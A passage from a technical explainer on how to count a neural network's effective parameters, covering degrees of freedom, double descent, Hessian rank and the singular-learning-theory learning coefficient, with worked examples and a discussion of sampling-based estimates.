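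The larger experiments trained networks with one to four hidden layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset of 5,000 examples. On the synthetic data, the networks had roughly 100 parameters per degree of freedom. Wider networks had more degrees of freedom. Among networks with the same number of parameters, deeper ones had fewer, which Gao and Jojic call "regularization-by-depth". But a deeper network with the same number of parameters must also be narrower, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

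Weight decay lowered the count sharply on all three datasets. Dropout (randomly switching units off) was used only in a preliminary training stage. It had little effect on the count for the synthetic data and a larger effect for the images, especially those in CIFAR-10.

Gao and Jojic also used the degrees of freedom to choose between architectures. Akaike's information criterion adds 2p to the deviance, where p is the number of parameters and the deviance is twice the negative log-likelihood on the training data. They replaced p with the degrees of freedom and compared the resulting ranking with the one from five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest. The rank correlation was about 0.99 on each dataset. With the parameter count it was between −0.67 and −0.95, so Akaike's original criterion tended to rank the worse networks higher.

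### When the model fits every label

Every model that reproduces its training labels has exactly n degrees of freedom by the classical count, whether it predicts smoothly or wildly between the training inputs. We therefore can't use this count to distinguish between such models, and the rank of the Hessian at an exact fit has the same limitation.

Curth and colleagues therefore define a count for any set of inputs. Let s(x) be the vector of weights that a smoother gives to the n training labels when it predicts at x. Their effective number of parameters is n times the average squared length of s(x) over the chosen inputs. For least squares on the training inputs, it equals p. For an average of the k nearest neighbours' labels, each weight is 1/k, so the count is n/k on any inputs. The count can differ from the trace because it measures the variance of the predictions. In the ridge example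 with α = 1, the count on the training inputs is 1.23, while the trace is 1.50.

The difference between old and new inputs is easy to calculate for linear regression with independent standard normal features. When there are more features than examples, assume that the fit uses the smallest coefficients that reproduce the labels. With n = 100, the expected counts are:

| Features | On training inputs | On new inputs |
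|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 102 |
| 90 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,111 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 |

Near 100 features, the fit has barely enough freedom to match the labels, so its coefficients are large and noise in any label can move a new prediction a long way. With 1,000 features, much smaller coefficients suffice. The count on new inputs peaks where the test error does in double descent. (A low count doesn't guarantee a low error, though. With 1,000 features, the predictions are stable partly because they shrink towards zero.)

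Curth and colleagues measured both counts for decision trees, gradient boosting and regression on random Fourier features, which are cosine waves of the inputs. They trained the models on 10,000 MNIST images. As in the tree experiment described earlier, each double-descent curve comes from adding parameters in one way and then in another. For boosting, which adds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, they first add more trees and then average several boosted models. In the regression, each new feature adds a fitted dimension until there are n dimensions. Further features only improve the n directions that the regression uses. By switching at other points, they could move the peak, remove it or create several.

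Plotting test error against the effective parameter count on new inputs makes the second descent overlap the first, so each way of adding parameters gives a conventional U-shaped or L-shaped curve. The count explains the shape of these curves, but it doesn't determine the error. Larger ensembles and richer sets of features have lower error at the same count. For trees, the count also leaves out part of the labels' influence, because it treats the splits as fixed even though they depend on the labels.

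Patil and colleagues define a different count that works for any prediction method. They find the ordinary least-squares regression that has the same gap between training error and error on new inputs as the model, and use that regression's number of features as the count. One version of the count reflects only the variance of the predictions, while another also includes their systematic error. In an example with 100 training points and up to 300 features, the model with the lowest test error had more than 100 features but a fairly low count.

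### Extending the count to trained networks

A neural network isn't a smoother in any obvious way, but Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, approximate it by one. With squared error, a gradient step changes the prediction at x by approximately

γ Σ ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ) (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where γ is the step size divided by the batch size and the sum runs over the batch. If we treat the gradients as given, this is a weighted sum of the labels plus a term that depends on the current predictions. Those predictions are themselves weighted sums of the labels from earlier steps, plus a contribution from the initial network. Substituting step by step gives the vector s(x) for the trained network.

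The approximation is accurate only for small steps. In distinguishing handwritten 3s from 5s, the approximation's error was negligible at small learning rates and orders of magnitude below that of a single linear approximation around the initial weights. Like the tree calculation, it treats as fixed something the labels influenced, here the gradients along the training path.

Jeffares and colleagues trained networks with one hidden ReLU layer to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As the width grew, the effective parameter count kept rising on training inputs, but on test inputs it fell once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data. Test error fell too. This extends the earlier result to neural networks, although only to small ones with a single output.

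The two counts also diverged in experiments on grokking, in which a network's test performance improves long after it has fitted the training data. They diverged both in a polynomial regression task and on MNIST with unusually large initial weights. With ordinary initial weights, the MNIST network generalized after about 100 steps instead of 100,000 and used far fewer effective parameters. It had to learn less from the labels because its initial predictions were already in a sensible range.

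### A count larger than the number of weights

Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, estimate degrees of freedom for networks with binary labels (0 or 1). They flip a tenth of the labels, rather than perturbing them slightly, and retrain. They continue with other examples until they have flipped each label once, and repeat the procedure 100 times. For each example, they then fit a line to the network's prediction as a function of the label, and they add up the slopes to get the estimate.

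They tested networks with one hidden layer of 2, 5 or 10 sigmoid units on 200 examples whose labels were unrelated to the inputs. The table shows results for ten hidden units and the weakest weight decay they tried, 0.01, with standard errors in brackets. The cross-validation estimate is the drop in log-likelihood from the training data to held-out data.

| Inputs | Parameters | Distinct inputs in the data | Label flipping | Cross-validation |
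|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 41 | 4 | 3.7 (0.1) | 3.2 (0.9) |
| 4 binary | 61 | 16 | 15.1 (0.2) | 18.8 (2.8) |
| 8 binary | 101 | about 139 | 124.2 (3.7) | 272 (40) |
| 8 continuous | 101 | 200 | 178.4 (1.0) | 404 (57) |

With two or four binary inputs, the estimate is close to the number of distinct inputs, as in the XOR example. With eight inputs, it exceeds the number of parameters, which is possible because the labels are binary. A network with 101 parameters can't match 200 arbitrary real numbers, but here it only had to put each output near 0 or 1, and it came close to doing so. A network that reproduced every label after every flip would have an estimate of 200. Increasing the weight decay to 0.1 lowered the estimate for continuous inputs from 178 to 116.

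Zhou and Landsittel prefer label flipping to cross-validation because it varies less and doesn't assume that the model is correct. It clearly does vary less, but the larger cross-validation values contain useful information. In a study of 189 births, a ten-unit network with all eight predictors of low birth weight had an estimated 125 degrees of freedom by label flipping and 270 by cross-validation. Its negative log-likelihood on held-out data was 293, compared with 117 for a model that ignored every predictor. The network made confident mistakes on new cases, which label flipping on the training inputs doesn't measure. When Zhou and Landsittel selected the predictors by cross-validation, the two estimates agreed, at about 9.

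### A flawed metaphor?

Janson and colleagues object to treating degrees of freedom as a measure of model size. Their example has two labels, each with true value A and noise of variance 1. The model is the best fit that uses only one of two variables, so it predicts the larger label exactly and predicts 0 for the other. With A = 10,000, the model has about 5,630 degrees of freedom in simulation, though one might expect between 1 and 2.

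The count is large because a tiny amount of noise determines which prediction is 10,000 and which is 0. For large A, the count is approximately A times the expected maximum of two standard normal variables, or 0.564A. Janson and colleagues prove a general result for methods that find the closest fit in a closed set that isn't convex, meaning that some average of two possible fits is not itself a possible fit. For any such method, there are true values at which the degrees of freedom grow without limit as the noise shrinks.

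Neural networks usually have non-convex sets of possible fits. On the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the earlier four-parameter network v ReLU(wx + b) + c has two equally good fits to the labels 0, 1 and 0, namely 0, ½, ½ and ½, ½, 0. Suppose that those labels are the true values, and that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If training always finds the best fit, noise decides between the two, and for small σ the degrees of freedom are

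2 + 0.28/σ

With σ = 0.1, this is 4.8, more than the number of parameters or examples. Of this, 2 is the rank of the Jacobian at either fit, and the other 2.8 comes from jumping between the two fits.

Small perturbations almost always miss these jumps. In the two-label example, the derivatives add up to 1 except where the labels are equal, so an estimate like Gao and Jojic's would almost certainly give 1 instead of 5,630. *Degrees of Freedom for Piecewise Lipschitz Estimators* (2016) proves that the true count exceeds the derivative-based one for best subset selection, which searches for the best group of predictors. Stein's formula requires a fit that changes without jumps, like the lasso's. Flipping labels can detect jumps in a network's fit, but it also measures the response to a much larger change.

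The value of 5,630 is still correct as a measure of the gap between training and test error. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) treats the excess over the expected number of selected variables as "search degrees of freedom", which come from using the data to choose the model. Splitting the count in the ReLU example the same way gives 2 for fitting and 0.28/σ for choosing where to put the bend. Janson and colleagues accept that the count measures the gap between training and test error, and reject only the idea that it must also measure the model's size or flexibility. Even with convex sets, where the count can't exceed the set's dimension, enlarging the model can lower the count.

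### What it costs

Gao and Jojic's method needs only one extra training run, but the two runs must match almost perfectly. Dividing by 10⁻⁵ multiplies any unrelated difference in a prediction by 100,000. The relative precision of 32-bit arithmetic is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which becomes an error of about 0.006 per prediction. Over 50,000 examples and nine independent classes, random errors of this size would change the count by only about 4. If training amplified them a thousandfold, the count would be off by about 4,000.

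Label flipping tolerates such differences but needs many more runs. At Zhou and Landsittel's settings, one estimate takes 1,000 retrainings. Flipping labels one at a time took two million retrainings for a single configuration tested on 100 datasets. Neither is practical for a network that takes days to train.

Jeffares and colleagues' method avoids retraining, but it requires the gradient for every training and test example at every training step. For 60,000 training images, the matrix of label weights alone has 3.6 billion entries, or about 29 gigabytes in 64-bit precision. Jeffares and colleagues think the method is probably impractical for very large networks without further approximations.

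With enough labelled test data, one can measure the generalization gap after a single training run. The effective parameter count on new inputs is more useful when labels are scarce, because it requires only the inputs. Curth and colleagues used this count to choose between boosted models that all had zero training error, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

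## What does the learning coefficient count that the Hessian rank misses?

The Hessian describes the loss near a minimum only to second order. For example, if the true slope is 0, the model abx fits it exactly at a = b = 0. The Hessian there is zero, so its rank counts no effective parameters. That count is too low, because most nearby weights give a wrong slope. The learning coefficient λ measures how much of the nearby weight space has a low loss, so it also accounts for directions in which the loss rises only at higher orders.

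Take a minimum w* of the expected loss, and let the excess loss at w be the loss there minus the loss at w*. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in a small ball around w* whose excess loss is below ε. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is a positive rational number and the multiplicity m is a positive whole number. Lau and colleagues call λ the local learning coefficient because it belongs to a single minimum. Watanabe's original learning coefficient covers the whole weight space and equals the smallest local value among the best weights.

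If the excess loss is a sum of p squares, the weights with excess loss below ε fill a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(p/2). The learning coefficient λ is the exponent, p/2, so the number to compare with other parameter counts is 2λ. If the excess loss is a sum of only d′ squares, the remaining directions don't affect the exponent, and 2λ = d′.

Lau and colleagues also interpret λ in terms of information. When the tolerance is already small, halving it adds about λ bits to the information needed to specify the weights. An ordinary parameter adds half a bit and a flat direction adds none. They also prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, so rescaling abx from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) changes only the constant c.

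### Why λ replaces p/2

Bayesian model selection scores a model by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior distribution of the weights. With n examples, weights with excess loss k have a likelihood of roughly e^(−nk) times that of the best weights. Weights with k well below 1/n keep nearly all of their likelihood, and weights with k well above 1/n contribute almost nothing. The average is therefore roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking the negative logarithm gives the penalty

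λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

on top of the training loss of the best weights. This argument ignores the random difference between training loss and expected loss, which Watanabe's proof controls. For a model without degeneracy, the penalty is BIC's (p/2) log n. If two regions of weight space fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ eventually holds nearly all the posterior probability.

### Two losses that the Hessian describes badly

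Suppose the excess loss is x² + y⁴. To keep it below ε, |x| can be at most ε^(1/2) and |y| at most ε^(1/4), so the area of the low-loss region is proportional to ε^(3/4). The learning coefficient λ is the exponent, 3/4, so 2λ = 1.5, with x contributing 1 and y contributing 1/2. The Hessian has rank 1 because y⁴ has no second-order term. The codimension (the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of equally good weights) is 2 because the origin is the only minimum.

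The second example is (ab)², which is the excess loss of the model abx with a true slope of 0, up to a constant factor. In the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the area with |ab| below δ is 4δ(1 + ln(1/δ)). Setting δ = √ε makes this proportional to √ε log(1/ε) for small ε, so λ = ½ and m = 2. The Hessian at the origin has rank 0, but 2λ is 1, as it is for any other true slope. The codimension is also 1, because the optimal weights form two crossing lines.

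The general way to find λ is to change coordinates until the excess loss becomes a product of powers, u₁^k₁ u₂^k₂ ⋯, and the volume element becomes u₁^h₁ u₂^h₂ ⋯, both up to factors bounded away from zero. Then λ is the smallest value of (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ, and m is the number of coordinates that attain this minimum. The loss (ab)² is already a product, and both coordinates give (0 + 1)/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For x² + y⁴, substituting x = uy² gives y⁴(u² + 1) with area element y² du dy, so λ = (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4.

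Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates always exist for analytic functions. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) says that finding them explicitly is generally impractical. For most networks, researchers therefore have to rely on bounds or on estimates from random samples of nearby weights.

### From the Hessian rank to the parameter count

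At a minimum, the counts always come in the same order:

Hessian rank ≤ 2λ ≤ codimension ≤ p

Muta and Imaizumi prove the first inequality for any local minimum of the expected loss, assuming that the loss on each example is an analytic function of the data and the weights. The minimum doesn't have to be an exact fit. Their proof uses the splitting lemma from singularity theory. If the Hessian has rank r, there are coordinates u and v, with r numbers in u and p − r in v, in which the excess loss is

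‖u‖² + R(v)

The remainder R has zero value, gradient and Hessian at the minimum, and it is never negative. Any weights with excess loss below ε therefore also have ‖u‖² below ε. The set of weights with ‖u‖² below ε has a volume proportional to ε^(r/2), so V(ε) shrinks at least as fast as ε^(r/2), and 2λ is at least r.

In the same coordinates, 2λ equals r plus the value of 2λ for R alone, which is the part the Hessian rank misses. This follows from a rule in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) that learning coefficients add when two nonnegative functions of separate variables are added. In the first example R is y⁴, which contributes ½ to 2λ.

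R can contribute at most half a parameter per direction. It has no second-order term, and it can't have a third-order term either, because that would make it negative on one side of the minimum. R therefore grows no faster than the fourth power of the distance, which gives 2λ ≤ (p + r)/2.

For the second inequality, note that near a minimum the excess loss is at most a constant times the squared distance to the nearest equally good weights. All weights within a distance proportional to √ε of that set therefore have excess loss below ε. If the set has codimension c, this surrounding tube has a volume proportional to ε^(c/2), so 2λ is at most c. (If the set has pieces of different dimensions, c refers to the largest piece.)

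### When counting flat directions is enough

The Hessian rank, 2λ and the codimension are all equal when the equally good weights form a smooth surface and the loss has positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to it. R is then zero, so λ counts nothing that the rank misses. All three counts are 1 for the model abx at a nonzero slope, and 200 for the 220-weight ReLU network at an exact fit with plenty of data and no duplicate or disconnected units. The ReLU network is not analytic, but the volume argument requires only that the expected loss behave quadratically.

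Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, use this case when they relate λ to half the rank of the Jacobian, on the condition that the quadratic approximation is exact. That condition usually fails at the weights they are interested in, where the Jacobian loses rank. At those weights, the rank is only a lower bound on 2λ.

An example from Muta and Imaizumi illustrates the difference. A linear network has three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, so it has 26 weights. The target needs only one hidden unit. These exact fits all compute the same function and differ only in the weights of the spare unit:

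| Spare unit's weights | Hessian rank | 2λ |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming zero, outgoing nonzero | 14 | 14 |
| Outgoing zero, incoming nonzero | 21 | 21 |
| Both zero | 12 | 14 |

The last setting is the simplest by Hessian rank but ties with the first by λ. When both sets of weights are zero, R behaves like ‖a‖²‖b‖², where a contains nine outgoing directions and b contains two incoming ones that the active unit can't reproduce. Keeping the two numbers in b small is the least restrictive way to keep this product small, so R adds 2 to the rank of 12.

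Muta and Imaizumi also bound the generalization gap near an exact fit. Their bound contains a term proportional to √(2λ/n) and another that depends on the size of the neighbourhood and does not shrink with more data. They first use a covering-number argument to derive a bound in terms of the Hessian rank, then replace the rank with the larger number 2λ. The bound is therefore not evidence that λ predicts generalization better than the rank does.

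Their theorem excludes ReLU networks, and their experiments with estimated values of λ did not clearly support the inequality for them. Some of the test settings had hidden units whose incoming weights were all zero, which puts the ReLU at its corner. The second derivatives may not exist there, so the problem could lie with the computed Hessian.

### Two linear layers with a target of zero

The network f(x) = W₂W₁x, in which both matrices are 2 × 2, has eight weights. At almost all settings of these weights, the Jacobian has rank 4, the number of entries in W₂W₁. If the correct output is always zero and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, the loss is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of W₂W₁. Every term in this polynomial has degree four in the weights, so the Hessian is zero at the origin.

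The exact fits are the pairs of matrices with W₂W₁ = 0. We can find their dimension by going through the possible ranks of W₁:

- If W₁ is zero, W₂ can be anything, which gives four dimensions.
- If W₁ is invertible, W₂ must be zero, which again gives four.
- If W₁ has rank 1, its determinant is zero, so it has three free numbers. W₂ must send the single output direction of W₁ to zero, which leaves one free number in each row of W₂. The total is five.

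The largest piece has dimension 5, so its codimension is 8 − 5 = 3. At a typical point of this piece, both matrices have rank 1 and the Hessian has rank 3. All three counts are equal there, so 2λ = 3.

The origin needs one more step, because several pieces meet there. Since the loss has degree 4, requiring it to be below ε at distance ρ from the origin is the same as requiring it to be below ε/ρ⁴ at distance 1. The share of directions that satisfy this is proportional to (ε/ρ⁴)^(3/2), the exponent coming from the points of largest volume on the unit sphere. In eight dimensions, a thin shell at distance ρ has volume proportional to ρ⁷, so the total is proportional to

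ε^(3/2) ∫ ρ⁷ ρ⁻⁶ dρ

The integral from 0 to 1 is finite, so 2λ = 3 at the origin too. (The formula for the share breaks down at distances below about ε^(1/4), but the volume there is only of order ε².)

| Exact fit | Hessian rank | 2λ | Codimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ zero, W₂ invertible | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both of rank 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| W₁ zero, W₂ of rank 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Both zero | 0 | 3 | 3 |

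*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) distinguishes "special" exact fits, where λ has its smallest value, from "generic" ones, where it can be larger. The first row of the table shows an exact fit that is not special.

With the best weights, the Bayesian penalty for the zero target is 1.5 log n, so 2λ is 3, while the BIC penalty is 4 log n. For any nonzero target, 2λ is 4. The learning coefficient therefore depends on the function the network has to learn, and for this network it is lowest for the zero function. Subtracting symmetries from the weight count misses this difference because it gives 4 for every target.

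### Why half the codimension works for linear networks

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove that λ is exactly half the codimension for every deep linear network trained with squared error on a linear target that the network can represent. They derive a formula for the codimension and show that it equals twice Aoyagi's formula for λ, which came from a resolution of singularities. This comparison proves the rule but doesn't by itself explain why it holds.

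The scaling argument explains part of this. A network with N layers of width d has Nd² weights, and with a zero target its loss has degree 2N. The volume concentrated at the origin could therefore lower 2λ to 2Nd²/(2N) = d². But the codimension is at most d², because setting a single matrix to zero gives an exact fit, so the origin cannot lower λ below half the codimension. Other points where pieces meet require Aoyagi's full calculation.

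Other losses can concentrate much more volume where their pieces cross. If the excess loss is [ab(a − b)]², the equally good weights form three lines through the origin, so the codimension is 1. The loss has degree 6 and there are two weights, so scaling gives 2λ = 2 × 2/6 = ⅔ at the origin, which is less than the codimension. With two lines instead of three, scaling gives exactly 1, the same as the codimension, and this tie produces the logarithm in the area for (ab)². 2λ also differs from the codimension for x² + y⁴, because the loss rises more slowly along y than the squared distance from the minimum.

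The codimension formula makes it easy to see the effect of depth. For linear networks of width 10:

| Layers | Weights | 2λ, zero target | 2λ, invertible target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 75 | 100 |
| 5 | 500 | 60 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 55 | 100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 55 | 100 |

With d units per layer, 2λ for a zero target stays at d(d + 1)/2 once there are at least d layers. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also find that the order of the layer widths doesn't change 2λ. For example, networks with widths 2-3-10 and 10-2-3 have 36 and 26 weights, but 2λ is 6 for both when the target is zero.

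The theorem concerns the global λ, the smallest value among the exact fits. The researchers who proved it expected the rule to hold at each exact fit separately but left that for later work. The rule does hold in all four rows of the 2 × 2 table.

Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, adds biases to these networks. Each output bias raises 2λ by 1, but the hidden biases are redundant, so they leave it unchanged. The 2 × 2 example with biases has 12 parameters and 2λ = 5.

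### One hidden layer with a smooth activation

The learning coefficient and the Hessian rank can differ much more when a network has nonlinear hidden units. For example, a network with one input, 100 tanh units, one output and no biases computes f(x) = Σ aⱼ tanh(bⱼx). The expansion of tanh has only odd powers, so the coefficient of x^k in the output is a constant times Σ aⱼbⱼ^k for k = 1, 3, 5 and so on. If the target is zero, all these sums must be small for the loss to be small.

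If every bⱼ is small, the high-order sums are tiny whatever the aⱼ are. Write δ = √ε and suppose that every bⱼ has size at most t = δ^(1/21). Such bⱼ fill a volume proportional to t¹⁰⁰. The sums of order 21 and above are then at most about δ without any restriction on the aⱼ. For each of the ten orders from 1 to 19, about a fraction δ/t^k of the aⱼ keeps the sum below δ. Since 1 + 3 + ⋯ + 19 = 100, the total volume is proportional to

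t¹⁰⁰ × δ¹⁰/t¹⁰⁰ = δ¹⁰ = ε⁵

This gives 2λ = 10 at the origin. The Hessian rank is 0, the codimension is 100 and the network has 200 weights, so every inequality in the chain is strict.

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, turns this trade-off into a general rule and compares it to shopping on a budget. For the spare hidden units, the rule selects conditions on the outgoing weights, starting with those whose corresponding powers have the lowest order. The orders of the selected conditions can add up to at most the number of incoming weights, and the number of outgoing weights limits how many conditions can be selected. Fractions of a condition are allowed. This selection gives an upper bound on the spare units' contribution to 2λ. Units needed to represent the target add all their incoming and outgoing weights to the count.

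For tanh networks with one input, the bound matches the exact value Aoyagi found in 2009. For swish, a smooth activation similar to ReLU, the available orders are 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which gives a bound of 10.45 for the same 100 units.

With more inputs, the bound can be too high. For a linear network with d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs, and a target of zero, Kurumadani's rule gives d², but the exact value is ¾d² when d is even. In the 2 × 2 example, the rule gives 4 and the exact value is 3.

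*A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) gives an upper bound on λ that grows like H^(M/(M+1)) for M inputs and a large number H of hidden units. With one input, the bound grows like the square root of H, in line with the tanh example. With ten inputs, the exponent is 10/11, so the bound grows almost as fast as H. For a zero target and one output, setting all the outgoing weights to zero shows that 2λ is at most H. With ten inputs, the leading term of the new bound falls below H only when H exceeds about half a million. The true λ could be well below both bounds.

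### ReLU networks

A ReLU has no power series around zero, so the budget rule doesn't apply. Aoyagi handles networks with one hidden ReLU layer by dividing the input space into regions where the same units are active throughout. The network is linear on each region, and units that are inactive everywhere are left out of the calculation.

Replacing tanh with ReLU in the 100-unit network lowers 2λ at the origin from 10 to 1. If every incoming weight bⱼ is positive, the network computes Σ aⱼbⱼ times ReLU(x). The loss then stays below ε if that one sum is small enough, so the volume is proportional to √ε. If the incoming weights have mixed signs, positive and negative inputs each require a different sum to be small, and the volume is proportional to ε. For small ε, the √ε volume is larger and determines the exponent, so 2λ = 1, even though the 200 weights can produce two independent slopes, one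 on each side of zero.

### Polynomial networks and the weights-minus-symmetries rule

For polynomial networks, we can say when subtracting the symmetries gives the right value of λ. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, considers targets that use the full architecture, meaning that no network with an inactive or duplicate unit computes them or comes arbitrarily close. Let d be the number of weights minus the dimension of the symmetry group. If the Jacobian has rank d at every exact fit in the allowed region of weight space, then

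λ = d/2

and the multiplicity is 1. The proof uses the constant rank theorem. Around each such fit, there are coordinates in which the network's coefficients depend on exactly d numbers and the excess loss behaves like the sum of their squares.

For the 3-2-1 network and any target that needs both hidden units, 2λ is 6 with cubing units. With squaring units it is 5, because the rotation is also a symmetry.

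Graziani shows that λ doesn't always fall where the set of reachable functions has a singular point. One such point is the pair (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)², which the four-layer squaring network can compute in inequivalent ways. The Jacobian has its full rank of 8 at each solution, so 2λ is still 8. λ depends on the weights around each solution, and having several separate solutions doesn't change it.

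If the Jacobian's rank drops to r at an exact fit where every unit is still in use, λ does fall. Graziani proves that 2λ is then at most (d + r)/2. This is the earlier limit, at most half a parameter for each missing direction, applied after removing the symmetries.

Such drops cannot happen if the power is high enough. Kohn and colleagues consider networks with L weight matrices and the same power r at every hidden layer, where the widest layer after the input has D units. They prove that if r exceeds 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1), the Jacobian loses rank only at weights where some hidden unit is inactive or duplicates another up to scale. With D = 3 and one hidden layer, any power above 54 is enough. For targets that use the full architecture, λ is then half the difference between the number of weights and the number of hidden units.

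Targets that need fewer units are different, because some of their exact fits have inactive or duplicate units. Kohn and colleagues interpret this as a form of Occam's razor, since Bayesian learning favours weights with a small λ. Their theorem identifies where the Jacobian loses rank but doesn't show that gradient descent ends there.

The effect can be large even in a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = b(ax)^r. The effective parameter count, 2λ, is 1 for a nonzero target. Graziani calculates that it is 1/r for a zero target, because a can be as large as δ^(1/r) before the output exceeds δ. With a zero target and r = 10, the network has 0.1 effective parameters, although it has two weights and a codimension of 1.

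## How do estimated learning coefficients compare with the other counts?

Researchers usually have to estimate λ, which they do by moving the weights randomly around their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises. The method of Lau and colleagues starts from the trained weights w* and repeats a small step many times:

Δw = (η/2) [−nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise

L is the average training loss per example, n is the number of examples, and a small random batch supplies the gradient. The gradient term pulls the weights downhill, the γ term tethers them to w*, and Gaussian noise of variance η in every direction pushes them around. If η is small, the weights eventually visit each point with a frequency roughly proportional to

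exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The estimate uses the average loss along this path, leaving out the early steps:

λ̂ = nβ [average of L(w) − L(w*)]

To see why this gives λ, we can ignore the tether and suppose that the volume of weights with excess loss below k is proportional to k^λ. The excess loss along the path then has a density proportional to k^(λ−1) e^(−nβk). Its mean is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ. A direction with ordinary curvature contributes ½ to λ however sharp it is, because sharper curvature also confines the weights more tightly.

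### What the settings do

The number β is an inverse temperature. At β = 1 the path samples the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and smaller values let it reach weights with higher loss. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, following Watanabe's work on the marginal likelihood. This choice also limits a downward bias in the estimate. In a model without degeneracy, the correct value is p/2, but the estimate at the minimum of the expected loss averages (1 − β)p/2, because other weights fit the noise in the training labels slightly better. That average would be zero at β = 1, but with β = 1/log n and a million examples it is only 7% too low.

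The tether γ keeps the path near w*, but it also makes very flat directions add almost nothing to the estimate. If the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature h contributes ½ h/(h + γ/(nβ)) to λ̂, so 2λ̂ equals the Gull–MacKay count with scale γ/(nβ). With a million examples and γ = 1, a direction with curvature 0.000014 counts as half a parameter.

Weaker localization can let in more degenerate weights. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the neighbourhood can never raise the exact λ, because λ is the smallest local value in the neighbourhood. In the 2 × 2 linear network with a zero target, 2λ is 4 where W₁ is zero and W₂ is invertible. It falls to 3 if the neighbourhood is large enough to include a W₂ of rank 1.

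The step size η matters most in practice. If η is too large, the path becomes unstable. Even below that limit, the estimate can be too high, since a direction at half the stability limit contributes twice what it should. If η is too small, the weights don't have time to spread out and the estimate is too low. For a quadratic loss, T steps can cover curvatures that differ by a factor of at most about 2T. For example, with a million examples, 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ are stable for curvatures up to about 2,800 but too few for curvatures below about 0.03. In such a run, the number of steps excludes far more directions than the tether does.

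An estimate λ̂ measures the learning coefficient at a particular scale of excess loss, around λ/(nβ). The exact λ is the limit as that scale goes to zero, and estimates can converge to it slowly. For the loss (ab)², with a and b between −1 and 1, perfect sampling would give 2λ̂ = 0.85 with a million examples and 0.92 with a trillion, while the exact value of 2λ is 1.

### Tests on deep linear networks

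In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested the method on random deep linear networks with between about 1,000 and 100 million weights. For the larger networks, they ran 50,000 steps each and averaged over only the last tenth. The estimates closely matched Aoyagi's theoretical values across the whole range, including when they first had to find the minimum by ordinary training. Some runs diverged, and the largest size class had only 54 results, versus about 100 in most others.

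Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all exact fits, and the fits that Furman and Lau tested could have had larger local values. Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by constructing exact fits whose local λ they could calculate. They compared five samplers, running each for 50,000 steps on a million examples.

For the most degenerate fits, each sampler's average error was close to zero at some step size. But a significant share of the runs with the plain sampler described above diverged at those step sizes. It is also hard to choose a step size without knowing the true learning coefficient. Two samplers that adapt the step size to each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and they more often ranked networks in the right order.

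The errors also depended on how degenerate the fit was. In networks of up to about 10,000 weights, the plain sampler was accurate at less degenerate fits but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers consistently overestimated λ at the less degenerate fits, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. Two momentum-based samplers did best on these small networks. Calculating the true λ of less degenerate fits takes too long in larger networks, so nobody knows whether this ranking holds there.

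One of the adaptive samplers, based on the optimizer RMSProp, has the advantage that its failures are easy to notice. When its step size is too large, it returns values far above p/2, the largest possible λ, or no number at all. The plain sampler can return a plausible wrong answer. Furman and Lau suggest checking the plain sampler by calculating how often an exact sampling method would accept its proposed steps, and reducing the step size if the rate is below 90%.

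They also rescaled neighbouring layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same. However, they had adjusted each layer's step size by hand to match the known rescaling. The exact λ stays the same under rescaling without any such adjustment.

### Why linear networks are an easy test

In a deep linear network, the global λ is half the codimension, so we can't use it to see how far λ can fall below that value. For this reason, Hitchcock and Hoogland warn against extrapolating from their results. The earlier network with 100 tanh units and a zero target is a much harder case, because 2λ is only 10 at the origin while the codimension is 100.

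Even a perfect sampler might not return 10 for that network, because the calculation applies when all the incoming weights are small. With a million examples, the typical excess loss would be about 0.00007. The calculation then allows incoming weights of up to about 0.8, which is barely within the small-weight limit.

For ReLU networks, Furman and Lau compared the method with a slower one that uses the whole dataset at every step and corrects its numerical errors. The two gave almost identical estimates on a network with two hidden layers of 20 units. This shows that random batches added little error there, but the true λ is unknown, so the temperature or the tether could have caused the same error in both estimates.

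### Three polygons

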